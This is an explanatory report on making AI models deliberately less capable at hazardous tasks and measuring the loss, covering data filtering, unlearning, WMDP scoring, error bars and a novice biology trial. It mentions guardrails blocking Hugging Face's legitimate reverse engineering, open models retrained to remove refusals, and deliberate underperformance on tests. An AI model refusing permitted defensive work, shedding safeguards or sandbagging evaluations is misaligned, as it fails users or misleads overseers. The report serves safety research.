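# Making an AI model deliberately less capable while keeping it useful, and measuring the trade-off

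## What does it mean to make a model less capable on purpose?

A developer might want a coding model that is good at repairing software but poor at attacking it. Both tasks require much of the same knowledge, because a programmer fixing a security hole usually has to work out how an intruder could exploit it.

Making an AI model less capable on purpose means changing it so that it does worse at one chosen thing but stays as useful as possible at the rest. That thing may be weapons biology, carrying out a long plan without help, or hacking, which some developers reduced in models they released in 2026. The methods differ mainly in when the developer steps in during the model's development.

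### How a model gets its abilities

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and the weights together hold what the model has learned. Models can have a great many weights. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, an eWeek article, reports that GLM-5.3, an open model released in August 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), has a base of 700 billion parameters. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. An algorithm adjusts them during training whenever the network makes a mistake, so a developer cannot open the file and delete the part about hacking.

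The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. Before training, workers collect and clean the data, and they can leave out examples that contain dangerous knowledge. During pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model's task throughout is to predict the next piece of text. This produces a "base model" that has broad information but little ability to use it helpfully.

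Many developers now add a stage called mid-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this stage keeps the same prediction exercise but shifts the material towards mathematics, code, worked reasoning and long documents. Developers mix the new material with the old because further training on one domain alone can weaken a model's general abilities. For Llama 3, for example, Meta gave new datasets a 30% share and kept the ordinary pretraining mixture for the other 70%. This risk to general abilities suggests that it may be hard to train away a single ability without affecting others.

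The last stage is post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the better attempts. This works without a human judge where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. Developers also use post-training to shape how the model responds to users, including teaching it to decline certain requests.

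The developer can intervene at any of these stages. They can withhold material before pretraining, choose what to emphasise in mid-training, decide which tasks the model practises, or train the finished model again to weaken an ability it already has.

### Inability, refusal, blocking and restricted access

When a model gives no useful answer to a request for a working attack on a web server, the user cannot easily tell why. The model may lack the ability, in which case no rewording or extra effort would produce a good answer, or it may have the ability but refuse because of its post-training.

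A refusal can also come from outside the model. People normally use a system built around a model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with an interface and other software. Such a system can include a filter that checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. The model itself may be able to help with a blocked request, and might even do so without the filter.

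The fourth possibility is that the user has not been approved for access. Baptista and Chen, in an August 2026 report on GLM-5.3, describe Anthropic's Mythos as a version of its Claude Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards, open only to vetted organisations. If that description is right, the public and the vetted organisations use models with much the same underlying abilities, and their results differ because of the safeguards and the admission policy. Neither product is a reduced model in the sense used here.

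People confuse these four because they look alike to the user. The differences become clear when somebody tries to get round them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September 2026, reports a test of this kind on Z.ai's model. With its refusals weakened, GLM-5.3 did about as well as before on science and lost only a few per cent on some of the hacking tests, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*.

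So the model had the ability all along, and the refusals had only blocked its use. If Z.ai had removed the ability itself, weakening the refusals would have exposed very little. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, but the result is not surprising. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) records thousands of open models already in circulation that people have retrained specifically to switch off their safeguards.

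Refusals, filters and vetting can still be the right tool, and they have the large advantage of leaving the model's abilities in place for people who should have them. But they differ from reducing the model's capabilities, and evidence that one of these approaches works is not evidence about the others.

### Directed and general reduction

The crudest way to make a model worse at hacking is a general reduction, which makes it worse at everything. A developer can do this by building a smaller network or training it for less time. Until recently, as Bengio and colleagues note, most improvement came from larger models, more data and more computing power, so cutting back on these gives up some of every ability they improved.

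Making a model less capable in general may also not make it much safer. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, and that the model combined them into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. It is a single demonstration with a skilled person in charge, but it shows that a smaller model can still be harmful.

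A directed reduction is meant to weaken one ability and spare the rest. This only makes sense if abilities can vary somewhat independently, and some evidence suggests they can. Bengio and colleagues call current capabilities "jagged", meaning that the same system can do hard tasks and fail at apparently simpler ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found something similar in July 2026 when it assessed GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. The model was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, but with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in hacking. The two-month gap is modest, but it shows that the two measures do not rise exactly together.

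Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 are closer to the case of the coding model. On CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming security flaws, the company reported 84.5% for its model and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, it reported 54.4% for its model and 78.0% for Mythos 5. By these figures, GLM-5.3 finds flaws as well as its rival but is much worse at exploiting them, which is roughly the profile the developer in that case wanted. Baptista and Chen add that nobody had independently verified the scores. A bigger problem is that the two companies built their models from different data and by different methods, so the difference between them doesn't show that a developer could take one model and reduce its ability to attack while preserving its ability to find flaws.

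### Knowledge and skill

A model can be weak at a task because it lacks knowledge or because it lacks skill. Knowledge consists of facts, such as what a certain protein does or which function in a programming language is unsafe. Skill is the ability to use those facts, such as by planning a sequence of steps, running an experiment on a broken program, or noticing that an approach has failed and going back.

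Training can build knowledge and reasoning habits separately, at least to some degree. Tu and colleagues say that question-and-answer data with short answers mostly builds factual knowledge, while data with long worked reasoning builds the habit of working through a problem. They add that researchers are still exploring what each format does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* goes further, claiming that mid-training instils habits (checking, backtracking, splitting a goal into smaller goals) rather than new knowledge. Its main evidence is the OctoThinker experiment, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on Qwen, whose mid-training had been full of reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama, whose mid-training had not. This is good evidence that habits matter. But the claim that mid-training adds no knowledge seems too strong, since Tu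 and colleagues list subject-specific material and knowledge-heavy questions among its normal ingredients.

GLM-5.3 is an example of a model gaining a skill late in training. eWeek reported that Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credited all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and to artificial training environments. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that this training included deliberate practice at finding vulnerabilities. Kumari describes an internal Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 did so in none. Four successes are few, and the account of the training is Z.ai's own. If that account is right, the facts the base model learned in pretraining were not enough for these attacks, and practice supplied what was missing.

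For a developer who wants a model to be weak at a particular skill, the easiest approach may be to leave out training that practices the skill, rather than remove the skill afterward. Carefully controlling the pretraining data will not be enough if a later stage trains the model in that skill.

Skill is probably harder than knowledge to reduce without harming other abilities. A particular fact may appear in a limited number of documents, which a developer can at least try to find. But testing a guess and backing up when it fails is a habit used in mathematical proofs, ordinary debugging and hacking alike, so removing it would make a coding model much worse at coding. Most capabilities a developer would want to reduce involve both knowledge and skill, and the mix affects which methods might work. Weapons biology depends more on knowledge, though laboratory work also takes skill. Long-horizon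 planning is nearly all skill.

### Target, adjacent and retained capabilities

In this report, the target capability is the knowledge or skill that the developer wants to reduce. The retained capabilities are everything the model should still do as well as it did before. The adjacent capabilities are the retained capabilities closest to the target, and reducing the target is most likely to damage them.

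| | Biology | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Target capability | Knowledge that would help someone turn a pathogen into a weapon | Building working attacks on other people's systems |
| Adjacent capabilities | General microbiology, vaccine research, diagnosis of infections | Finding flaws, debugging, checking that a repair holds |
| Other retained capabilities | Mathematics, translation, programming | Writing new programs, explaining code, mathematics |

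The borders between target and adjacent capabilities are less firm than they look in the table. Baptista and Chen describe turning a discovered flaw into a working attack as a standard part of defensive security research, because it shows that the flaw is real. A security team could therefore reasonably class the target in the software row as an adjacent capability. The classification matters a good deal, since defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

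In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, wanted AI help investigating a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. The guardrails on leading closed models blocked its attempts at reverse engineering, apparently because they looked like an attack, so the company turned to open-weight models, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The closed models were restricted by guardrails, not by a reduction in capability. But if the developers of the open models had removed skill at reverse engineering from them, Hugging Face would have had no model to use, and no vendor could have fixed the problem by granting an exception. Developers who decide which skills to remove are also choosing which users to disappoint, and measuring the model can't settle that choice.

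### Why open weights make the question pressing

A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access. It can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, ban accounts and quickly improve its filters. A company that releases open weights lets anyone download them, run them on private hardware and alter them. It cannot recall the model after that, and it generally cannot see what people do with it.

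This changes how much protection the four barriers give. Vetting ends when the weights are published. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. A filter is separate software, so a person running the model at home can leave it out. Refusals come with the weights, but people who have the weights can remove them, and Kumari reports that several developers put out modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. If a safeguard turns out to be weak, the developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch to it.

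A model's inability to do something is the only barrier that stays with the weights wherever they are copied and doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. This is the main argument for reducing a capability in an open model, but it holds only as long as the inability lasts. Someone who can retrain a model to stop refusing can also try to teach it the missing subject, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists adding harmful capabilities among the ways users tamper with open models. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cited evidence that filtering the pretraining data protects open models more robustly, but judged the techniques for open models immature overall.

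There is not much time to improve them. The same update put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. By September 2026, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind on a set of hacking tests, according to Kumari. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* accordingly asks for a demanding test before any release of weights, in which testers deliberately retrain the model for harm and see how harmful it becomes.

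## How are the loss and the remaining usefulness measured?

The comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 did not show whether a developer can weaken one ability and spare the rest. To find out, a developer needs two models that differ only in whether that ability was weakened, tests of the abilities it wants to reduce and the ones it wants to keep, and an estimate of how much the scores could differ by chance.

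### Choosing the tests

The developer first picks test sets for the target capability, the adjacent capabilities and the other retained capabilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained small models on data without medical content. They used medicine as a substitute for dangerous subjects, which models of that size learn too poorly to test. They tested the target capability with medical papers, the adjacent capability with biology papers, and the rest with papers from other fields, including philosophy. For each set they measured how well a model predicted the text. They also gave their largest models exam questions and open questions about health.

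The adjacent set matters because an average over many subjects can hide a serious loss in one of them. MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (*ICCU*, 2026). If the scores in two subjects fell by 30 points each, and every subject counted equally, the average would fall by only about one point. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Zephyr-7B to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. Its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply.

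Researchers disagree on whether virology should be kept or removed. Li and colleagues counted introductory virology as knowledge to keep, while Rathi and Radford included virology in the medical knowledge they aimed to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filtered material related to biological threats out of a model's training data, left virology out of both its general and its harmless-biology tests because it overlapped too much with the target. That choice is defensible, but it means the harmless-biology score can't show damage to virology, where damage was most likely.

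### Training a matched comparison

The cleanest comparison is with a second model that has the same design and amount of training but was not made less capable. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models were trained on some of it twice to reach the same total. Without this repetition, a lower score might have been due only to less training.

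Filtering can also remove exam-like documents and so leave a model unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents. On questions about hazardous biology, the unfiltered model's accuracy rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at about ten points, which is good evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge of the subject and was not just bad at the format.

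Training matched models is expensive. The computing contract for all the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000, even though its models were far smaller than the leading ones. Unlearning is cheaper to study because the original model can serve as the comparison. But further training on any text can change a model, so a careful developer would also train a copy of the original on the same amount of neutral text for comparison.

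### Correcting for guesses: an invented example

On a test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing. The usual correction rescales the score so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect paper as one:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose a developer tests three models on four-option questions. All the numbers here are invented.

| Model | Target score | Target, corrected | General score | General, corrected |
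|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 80% | 73.3% | 85% | 80.0% |
| Reduced model | 50% | 33.3% | 84% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary smaller model | 50% | 33.3% | 60% | 46.7% |

The reduced model has lost 40 of the full model's 73.3 corrected points on the target, or about 55% of its above-chance ability. On the general test, it has lost 1.3 of 80 points, or about 2%. Without the correction, the loss on the target would appear to be 30 of 80 points, or only 38%.

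The smaller model is just as weak on the target as the reduced model, but it scores 60% on the general test, compared with 84% for the reduced model. The directed method therefore gave a general score 24 percentage points higher than building a weaker model did.

Selectivity puts the two losses into one number:

selectivity = share of target ability lost / share of retained ability lost

The selectivity is about 33 for the reduced model and 1.3 for the smaller one. This ratio is convenient but unstable, because its denominator, the loss on the general test, is often close to zero. If the reduced model had scored 84.5% on that test, its selectivity would have doubled to about 65, though users wouldn't notice the difference. Anyone who reports a selectivity should also give the two losses and calculate a separate figure for the adjacent capabilities.

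Percentages also depend on how hard the questions happen to be. Compute-equivalent loss is an alternative that uses training compute as the yardstick. It is the factor by which a developer would have to cut training compute for an ordinary model to be as weak on the target as the reduced one:

compute-equivalent loss = compute used for the reduced model / compute an ordinary model needs for the same target performance

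Rathi and Radford compared the filtered model's training compute with the compute at which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally badly. To estimate the second quantity, they trained unfiltered models of several sizes, plotted each model's error on medical text against its training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, and joined the points with lines. For their largest models, the ratio was about 7,000 when they removed individual tokens and about 30 when they removed whole documents. The 7,000 figure probably relies on extending the line well below the smallest model they trained, because their models covered about two orders of magnitude of compute and 7,000 is almost four.

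### Why an ordinary weaker model belongs in the comparison

A low target score on its own could come from a model that is bad at everything, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, measured how far benchmarks agree when they rank the same models. On its scale, 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median for pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. (Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.)

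Part of this correlation comes from the choice of models. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark with scores for models from both 2019 and 2025 will correlate with nearly every other one. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common. The correlation among models of the same age is probably lower, though these figures don't show by how much.

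Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive. The second, which was only borderline significant, separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. It was high for models that were good at working through tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The analysis filled in missing scores from similar models, which may make the benchmarks look somewhat more alike than they are.

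Two explanations would fit such data. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" explanation, abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Directed reduction has much better prospects if the contingent explanation is right, because a developer could then choose not to develop one of the abilities. If the deep explanation were fully right, making a model worse at hacking would also make it worse at coding. Epoch AI takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. That seems reasonable, but correlations among models whose developers were mostly trying to improve everything can't settle the question. An experiment that lowers one ability without lowering the others is better evidence.

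*Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on around half of the AI safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked general capability and training compute, so developers could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. On measures of weaponization risk, however, more capable models tended to score as less safe, so a developer could improve its safety result by releasing a less capable model.

A developer that can't afford to train a smaller model for comparison can still estimate the effect of a reduction from benchmark scores. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index and fits a curve for each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its index level. A directed reduction should put the target score far below its curve while the other scores stay close to theirs. This estimate is rougher than a matched comparison, since models at the same level can differ for many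 reasons besides a deliberate reduction.

### WMDP, the usual test of hazardous knowledge

Many studies of capability reduction measure the loss with the same test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. An early version had 4,157 questions. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

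Publishing a list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous knowledge. In biology, for example, they included questions on reverse genetics, which means rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Specialists wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and Li and colleagues removed sensitive material.

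*The WMDP Benchmark* withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, though the withheld questions were also multiple-choice and came from the same writers.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps for making a weapon. The conclusion about low scores assumes that the model isn't deliberately underperforming, which takes separate tests to establish.

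Many of the questions are also too easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology set. The correction for guessing would credit this rule with 28% of the possible knowledge of the subject. When they showed three language models only the answer options, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 32% of the set, whereas independent random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions.

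They made two repaired versions. The first, Robust MCQA, drops those 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The table gives the scores of their unfiltered model and two filtered ones. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list. The weak filter checked flagged documents in the final stage of training a second time, so that harmless ones could stay. The shares lost are calculated from the published scores.

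| Biology questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Share of above-chance score lost (strong, weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 46%, 42% |
| 405 with shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% | 50%, 34% |
| 868 in Robust MCQA | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 47%, 51% |

The strong filter seems to work better on the full set, but the weak one is slightly ahead on the repaired set, by less than one point, which is too little to mean much. Still, a developer who looked only at the full set might have filtered more strictly without removing any more knowledge from the model.

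The second version, Verified Cloze, has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the four options together. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for the answer's length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing, while the unfiltered model scored 36.3%. The filters removed nearly all of the measured ability in this format, compared with roughly half in the other format.

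How much a filtered model still knows probably lies somewhere between what the two formats suggest. Even after the repair, some multiple-choice questions can be answered by guesswork. The cloze format is hard even for models that know the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, fell from 72% on the full set to 46% on Verified Cloze. The unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance on the cloze test, which leaves little room to measure what a filtered model still knows.

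### How certain is a difference?

A test score is an estimate, because the questions are a sample of all those that experts could have written. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 50% on the 1,273 biology questions, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 2.7 points either way. For the same score on the 408 chemistry questions, the interval extends almost 5 points either way.

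Questions are often not independent, for instance when several are about the same virus or the tester asks the same question many times. *evalci* (2026) cites work in which standard errors that allowed for repeated sampling were more than three times as large as those that did not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical published errors are 40 to 60% too small. If so, an error reported as 1.4 points would really be between 2.3 and 3.5 points.

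Testing both models on the same questions makes the estimated difference between them much more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference question by question, so that questions both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. For two models that each score around 50%, the standard error of the difference is 2 points if they answer separate sets of 1,273 questions, but 0.9 points if they answer the same set and disagree on only a tenth of it. Averaging repeated answers can also help. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), it cut the error of a paired comparison on HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, from about 4 points to between 1 and 2. Pairing suits reduced models particularly well because they should answer most questions on retained subjects as the full model does.

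Developers often want to claim that a reduction did not harm the model's other abilities, but the usual statistical test is poorly suited to supporting that claim. Suppose the general test in the invented example had 2,000 questions, and the full and reduced models disagreed on a tenth of them. The drop from 85% to 84% would then have a 95% interval running from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.4. Since the interval includes zero, the developer could truthfully report "no significant loss". Using fewer questions would have made that result even more likely.

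*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) deals with the same problem in models that developers have shrunk to run more cheaply. It proposes declaring a margin in advance and then testing whether the difference is smaller than that margin in both directions. For a reduced model only a loss matters, so testing in that direction is enough. With a margin of two points, the developer in the example would fail the test, because the one-sided 95% bound allows a loss of 2.2 points. With 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU, the same one-point drop would pass, because the bound would be about 1.4 points. The drop would also be statistically significant, meaning that the loss is real but smaller than the developer had decided to tolerate.

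The developer has to set the margin before seeing the scores, because otherwise it can choose one that the model already meets. Deciding how much loss is tolerable requires a judgement about users, and a margin that is fine for general knowledge may be too generous for a subject close to the one being removed. O'Brien and colleagues make a weaker claim when they report "no observed degradation" in unrelated capabilities. Their weakly filtered model scored about one point below the unfiltered one on MMLU and about two points above it on LAMBADA, a reading test. These results make a large general loss unlikely, but they don't establish that the loss was below any stated limit.

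Random variation in training adds a further error that more test questions can't reduce. Two ordinary models trained the same way from different random starting points will usually score a little differently. A developer who trains only one ordinary model and one reduced model can't tell that difference from an effect of the reduction. Training several of each would separate the two, but would take several times as much compute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends a check that takes less compute, which tests the procedure itself by comparing two samples from the same model. The true difference between them is zero, so a procedure that often finds a difference is unreliable.

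### Usefulness to users

Even an exact benchmark score is only a proxy for usefulness. MMLU weights each subject by its number of questions, which is unrelated to what a developer's customers ask for. A better measure would use real tasks and weight each kind by how often users need it.

The measured loss can depend heavily on how much each type of task counts toward the average. Suppose a reduced coding model's success rate falls by 30 percentage points on security debugging and stays the same on everything else. If security debugging makes up 2% of all requests, the average success rate falls by 0.6 points, but for a security team that uses the model for it in 60% of requests, the average falls by 18 points. A developer should therefore report results for the groups most likely to lose, as well as for the average user. Open-ended tests can also detect losses that multiple-choice questions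 miss, such as less coherent answers, so Li and colleagues also scored their models on conversation.

### Harm and the need for trials with people

The gap between test scores and real-world effects is probably larger for harm than for usefulness. Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work, and a model that answers questions about virology may or may not help with it. The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

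The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet. All participants worked without guidance, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

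Four people in the group with models managed it (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was again not significant, but an interval this wide doesn't rule out that models cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be far harder.

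Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, and the models are now old.

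Still, these models did very well on biology benchmarks, but novices got much less out of them than the scores might suggest. The novices struggled to get accurate DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If hands-on skill was the main obstacle, halving a model's WMDP score might barely change what a novice can achieve. The reduction might matter more for trained biologists, whom this trial did not study.

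Measuring the effect of a reduction directly would take a trial in which some people use the full model and others the reduced one. It would probably need many more participants than Hong and colleagues' trial, which they estimated had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The difference between a full and a reduced model is also likely to be smaller than the difference between a full model and none. Recording how far people get, and not only whether they finish, would make such a trial more sensitive. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

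## Can a capability be kept out by filtering the training data?

Data filtering means leaving material about the target capability out of the training data so that the model has no chance to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues used this method to make the filtered models whose biology scores appear above. A training set can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to do the filtering, and it makes mistakes.

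### Building a filter

The developer first has to define the unwanted material, usually by collecting examples. O'Brien and colleagues used two sets of papers released with the WMDP test, 24,453 related to biological threats and 66,360 on general biology. A filter trained only on scientific papers might miss the same knowledge in a news story, a lecture or an exam question, so they had one language model rewrite papers in those forms and a larger one label about 75,000 web pages.

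O'Brien and colleagues then trained a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to be unwanted, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Running even a small model over every document takes a lot of computing, so they first screened the documents for technical terms. A language model picked out terms from the threat-related papers, and the researchers kept the 6,178 that were fairly specific to such papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training set.

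The developer can drop the remaining 8% outright, as the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* did, or have the classifier score each document between 0 and 1 and drop those above a chosen threshold. *Deep Ignorance* also used the second method, with a threshold of 0.0105, which removed any document that the classifier gave more than about a 1% probability of being unwanted.

The last step before training is to replace the documents that were removed. For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues used documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science roughly constant. They also tried false replacements, having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related papers with wrong information and adding the results to the final stage of training. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the model's score on hazardous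 biology. They suspect that the false papers still taught the model enough about the subject to guess better.

Building and running the most thorough version of the filter used 0.83% as much computing as training the model, partly because O'Brien and colleagues didn't need a large language model for the main filtering run. A filter's main drawback is that it removes some harmless text by mistake.

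### What the mistakes cost

A filter can drop harmless documents (false positives) or let harmful ones through (false negatives). In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the threat-related documents. But on a test set that included web pages, only 44% of the documents it caught were threat-related.

The list flagged about 35 million of the 410 million documents in the full pretraining set. O'Brien and colleagues then ran the classifier on these with a threshold of 0.5, and it confirmed only about 4 million. The classifier surely missed some harmful documents, but most of the 35 million were probably harmless. The list included "bioinformatics" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that ordinary biology laboratories use every day. The strong filter would have dropped any paper that mentioned both.

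False negatives are harder to count, but even a low miss rate can let through a lot of text. If the pretraining set held 4 million threat-related documents and the list missed 2% of them, about 80,000 would have stayed in, more than three times the number of threat-related papers that O'Brien and colleagues started from. This is a rough guess, and 80,000 documents would be a tiny share of the training data.

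Rathi and Radford measured how much wrong labels matter by randomly flipping some of their filter's decisions and training models on the resulting data. A small increase in errors made a nearly accurate filter much less effective, but further errors mattered less and less. Their best classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, so better labels might have made filtering considerably more effective.

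A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. The filter then removes nearly all of the unwanted text along with much of the harmless text, and a large enough model can still learn other subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that this works in models of up to 521 million parameters. But the stricter filters also made the models worse at everything, so the developer has to compensate with more training compute.

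### Results from filtering whole documents

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The table compares it with the filters in the other two studies.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
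|---|---|---|---|
| Material removed | Biological threats | Weapons of mass destruction | Medicine |
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium", no figure given | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters |
| Training data | 550 billion tokens, mostly English web pages | Not disclosed | Educational web pages |
| Filter | Keyword list, with or without a classifier | Small fine-tuned language model | Classifier for single tokens |
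| Effect on the target | About half of the above-chance score lost on repaired WMDP questions | A third of the above-chance score lost on WMDP | Scores near chance on two medical exams |
| Effect on the rest | Average of four general tests went from 56.1% to 55.5% (strong filter) or 57.9% (weak filter) | No significant drop | Slight loss in biology, none noticeable elsewhere |
| Computing cost of the filter | Up to 0.83% of training | Not stated | A small fraction of training |

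O'Brien and colleagues trained four filtered models, using the keyword list with or without the classifier in each of the two stages of training. All four lost a similar amount of hazardous knowledge. They scored 0.1 to 1.8 points lower than the unfiltered model on MMLU, the general knowledge test, but all scored higher on LAMBADA, the reading test, by up to 7 points. Removing papers about viruses is unlikely to improve a model's reading score, so the gain probably comes from chance differences between training runs or from changes in the mix of text. Either could also hide a real loss of a point or two.

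Another reason to be cautious about the target scores is that the threat-related papers O'Brien and colleagues used to define the unwanted material include some from which experts had written the WMDP questions. The filter therefore targeted the test's sources, and the models may have lost less knowledge of dangerous topics that the test leaves out.

In Chen and colleagues' study, filtering lowered the model's score by only 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, on a test where guessing gives 25%. That is a third of the model's margin above guessing, but the unfiltered model knew so little that the figure is a poor guide to what would happen to a model that knew the subject well. Chen and colleagues also chose their filtering threshold after trying several, which tends to make a result look better than it is. When they made the filter too strict, the main damage was to adjacent capabilities, in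 this case ordinary chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues' most useful finding may be about choosing a classifier. They compared several on test documents written by language models, using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that were harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, followed by a small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used the small model, and in one version added Sonnet as a second step. That version failed completely, and the model trained on the data it filtered scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data.

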